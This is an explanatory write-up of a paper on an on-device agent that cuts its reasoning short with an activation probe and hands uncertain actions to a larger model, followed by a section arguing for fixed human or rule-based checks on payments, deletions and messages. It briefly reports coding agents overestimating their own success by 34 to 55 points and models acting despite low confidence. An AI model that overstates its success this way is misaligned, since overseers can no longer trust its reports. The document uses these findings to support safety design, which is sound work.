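*Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) describes an agent that runs a small model on a local device and can call a larger model over a network. One threshold determines when the small model stops thinking about its next action. A second determines whether the device carries out that action or leaves the choice to the larger model.

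The small model is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. As the model reasons, a probe reads its activations every 16 tokens and scores how likely the intended action is to stay the same. To train the probe, Farzaneh and Simeone cut off recorded chains of reasoning at many points and checked whether the action at that point, and at every later one, matched the action after full reasoning. When the probe's score passes the first threshold $\lambda_L$, the software ends the reasoning and the model writes its action. The software then computes a second score, $U$, the negative mean log-probability of the action's tokens, so a higher $U$ means less confidence.

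If $U$ is at most $\lambda_D$, the device carries out the action. Otherwise it sends the history to the larger model and carries out that model's action. Either way, the result goes into the history and the small model starts generating its reasoning for the next step.

For example, with $\lambda_L = 0.80$ and $\lambda_D = 0.084$, the model might think for 400 tokens until the probe's score reaches 0.83. If its action then has $U = 0.12$, the larger model takes over because $U$ is above $\lambda_D$. This $U$ corresponds to a geometric mean token probability of about 0.89, and $\lambda_D$ corresponds to about 0.92.

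The thresholds affect each other. Longer reasoning often raises a small model's confidence in its action even when the action is wrong, which lowers $U$ and prevents the handover. Cutting the reasoning short keeps $U$ higher, so more actions go to the larger model. Farzaneh and Simeone therefore tune both thresholds together, using complete runs. The success rate they measure reflects the effects of any dependence between steps and any errors the agent repaired, which avoids the problem of multiplying step confidences.

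On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, they tried 45 pairs of thresholds. A pair had to solve at least 69% of problems and send at most 70% to the larger model, and the chance of certifying any unsuitable pair had to be at most 10%. Each pair therefore had to pass the exact test at $0.10/45 \approx 0.0022$. In one sample of 154 problems, the pair in the example solved 123, for a probability of 0.0018, and passed. The small model alone solved 119, for a probability of 0.013, and failed. Averages over 50 such samples, measured on the remaining problems, were:

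| Design | Solved | Sent to the larger model | Thinking tokens, small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, full thinking | 71.9% | 0% | 1,183 |
| Small model, short thinking | 62.0% | 0% | 422 |
| Full thinking, then possible handover | 77.9% | 78.6% | 1,206 |
| Short thinking, then possible handover | 71.4% | 34.6% | 422 |
| Larger model only | 81.0% | 100% | none |

The complete design solved no more problems than the small model with full thinking. It saved 761 of the small model's tokens per problem but called a 32-billion-parameter model on a third of the problems. The token count leaves out the larger model's thinking, which is generally longer. If computation is roughly proportional to tokens times parameters, those calls used at least twice as much computation as the short thinking saved. The design makes sense where the device's battery or speed is the bottleneck, and less sense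 where total computation matters.

MBPP needs only one action per problem. On HotpotQA, with up to seven actions per question, the design used 742 thinking tokens, compared with 1,312 for full thinking with handover. In a simulated house, with up to six actions per task, it used 64% fewer thinking tokens. The models are weak by current standards, and the certified success rate on HotpotQA was only 22%.

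A fixed token limit again does well as a baseline. On school mathematics problems from GSM8K, stopping after 80 tokens solved 93.3% and sent 15.9% to the larger model. The probe solved 91.3% and sent 22.1%, though it used only 17 tokens.

### Actions that need a fixed check

Neither threshold takes account of what the action does. If the model is sure enough, the device will delete a folder as readily as it opens one. Lin and colleagues' test of whether stepping in would change the outcome does take the action's effects into account. For an intervention $i$, with $U$ now standing for the value of the outcome, they write the expected gain as

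$$A_i(h_t) = \mathbb{E}[U \mid i, h_t] - \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{continue}, h_t].$$

Suppose an agent's next action has a 30% chance of being wrong, and a check by a person costs $1 and always catches the error. If the mistake would be opening the wrong file, which costs $2 to fix, the check saves $0.60 on average, less than it costs. If the mistake would be emailing the wrong customer, which costs $50, the check saves $15 on average and is worth making, even though the agent's confidence is the same.

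For very harmful errors, no confidence score is reliable enough to replace the check. If an error does 1,000 times as much harm as a right action does good, the agent should act alone only when the probability that its action is right is above 99.9%. An engineer would need about 3,000 labelled examples with no errors to show with 95% certainty that actions above some confidence threshold go wrong at most 0.1% of the time. The engineer would need to repeat the test after a change of model or task. The coding agents described above overestimated their success by 34 to 55 percentage points.

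The harness should therefore always check certain kinds of action, however confident the agent is. These include payments, messages to other people, publication, deletion without a backup, changes to access rights and movements of machinery near people. The check can be a person's approval or a simple software rule, such as a list of permitted recipients. Often the harness can make the action reversible instead, by saving a draft or moving a file to a recycle bin. Lin and colleagues also describe capability gating, in which the system grants or withholds classes of action before the run begins, so that safety doesn't depend on a good estimate at each step.

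These checks have to be part of the harness because a model may not act on its own low confidence, as the experiment with the failing search tool showed. Lin and colleagues cite a similar result for robots, which continued despite signs that they had misperceived the scene. The harness should also limit steps and spending, to stop runs in which confidence never falls.

An agent also has to check its confidence before it takes an action that restarting can't undo, such as sending an email. Confidence was most informative at the end of a run, and restarting at that point worked well for research agents because web searches don't change anything.
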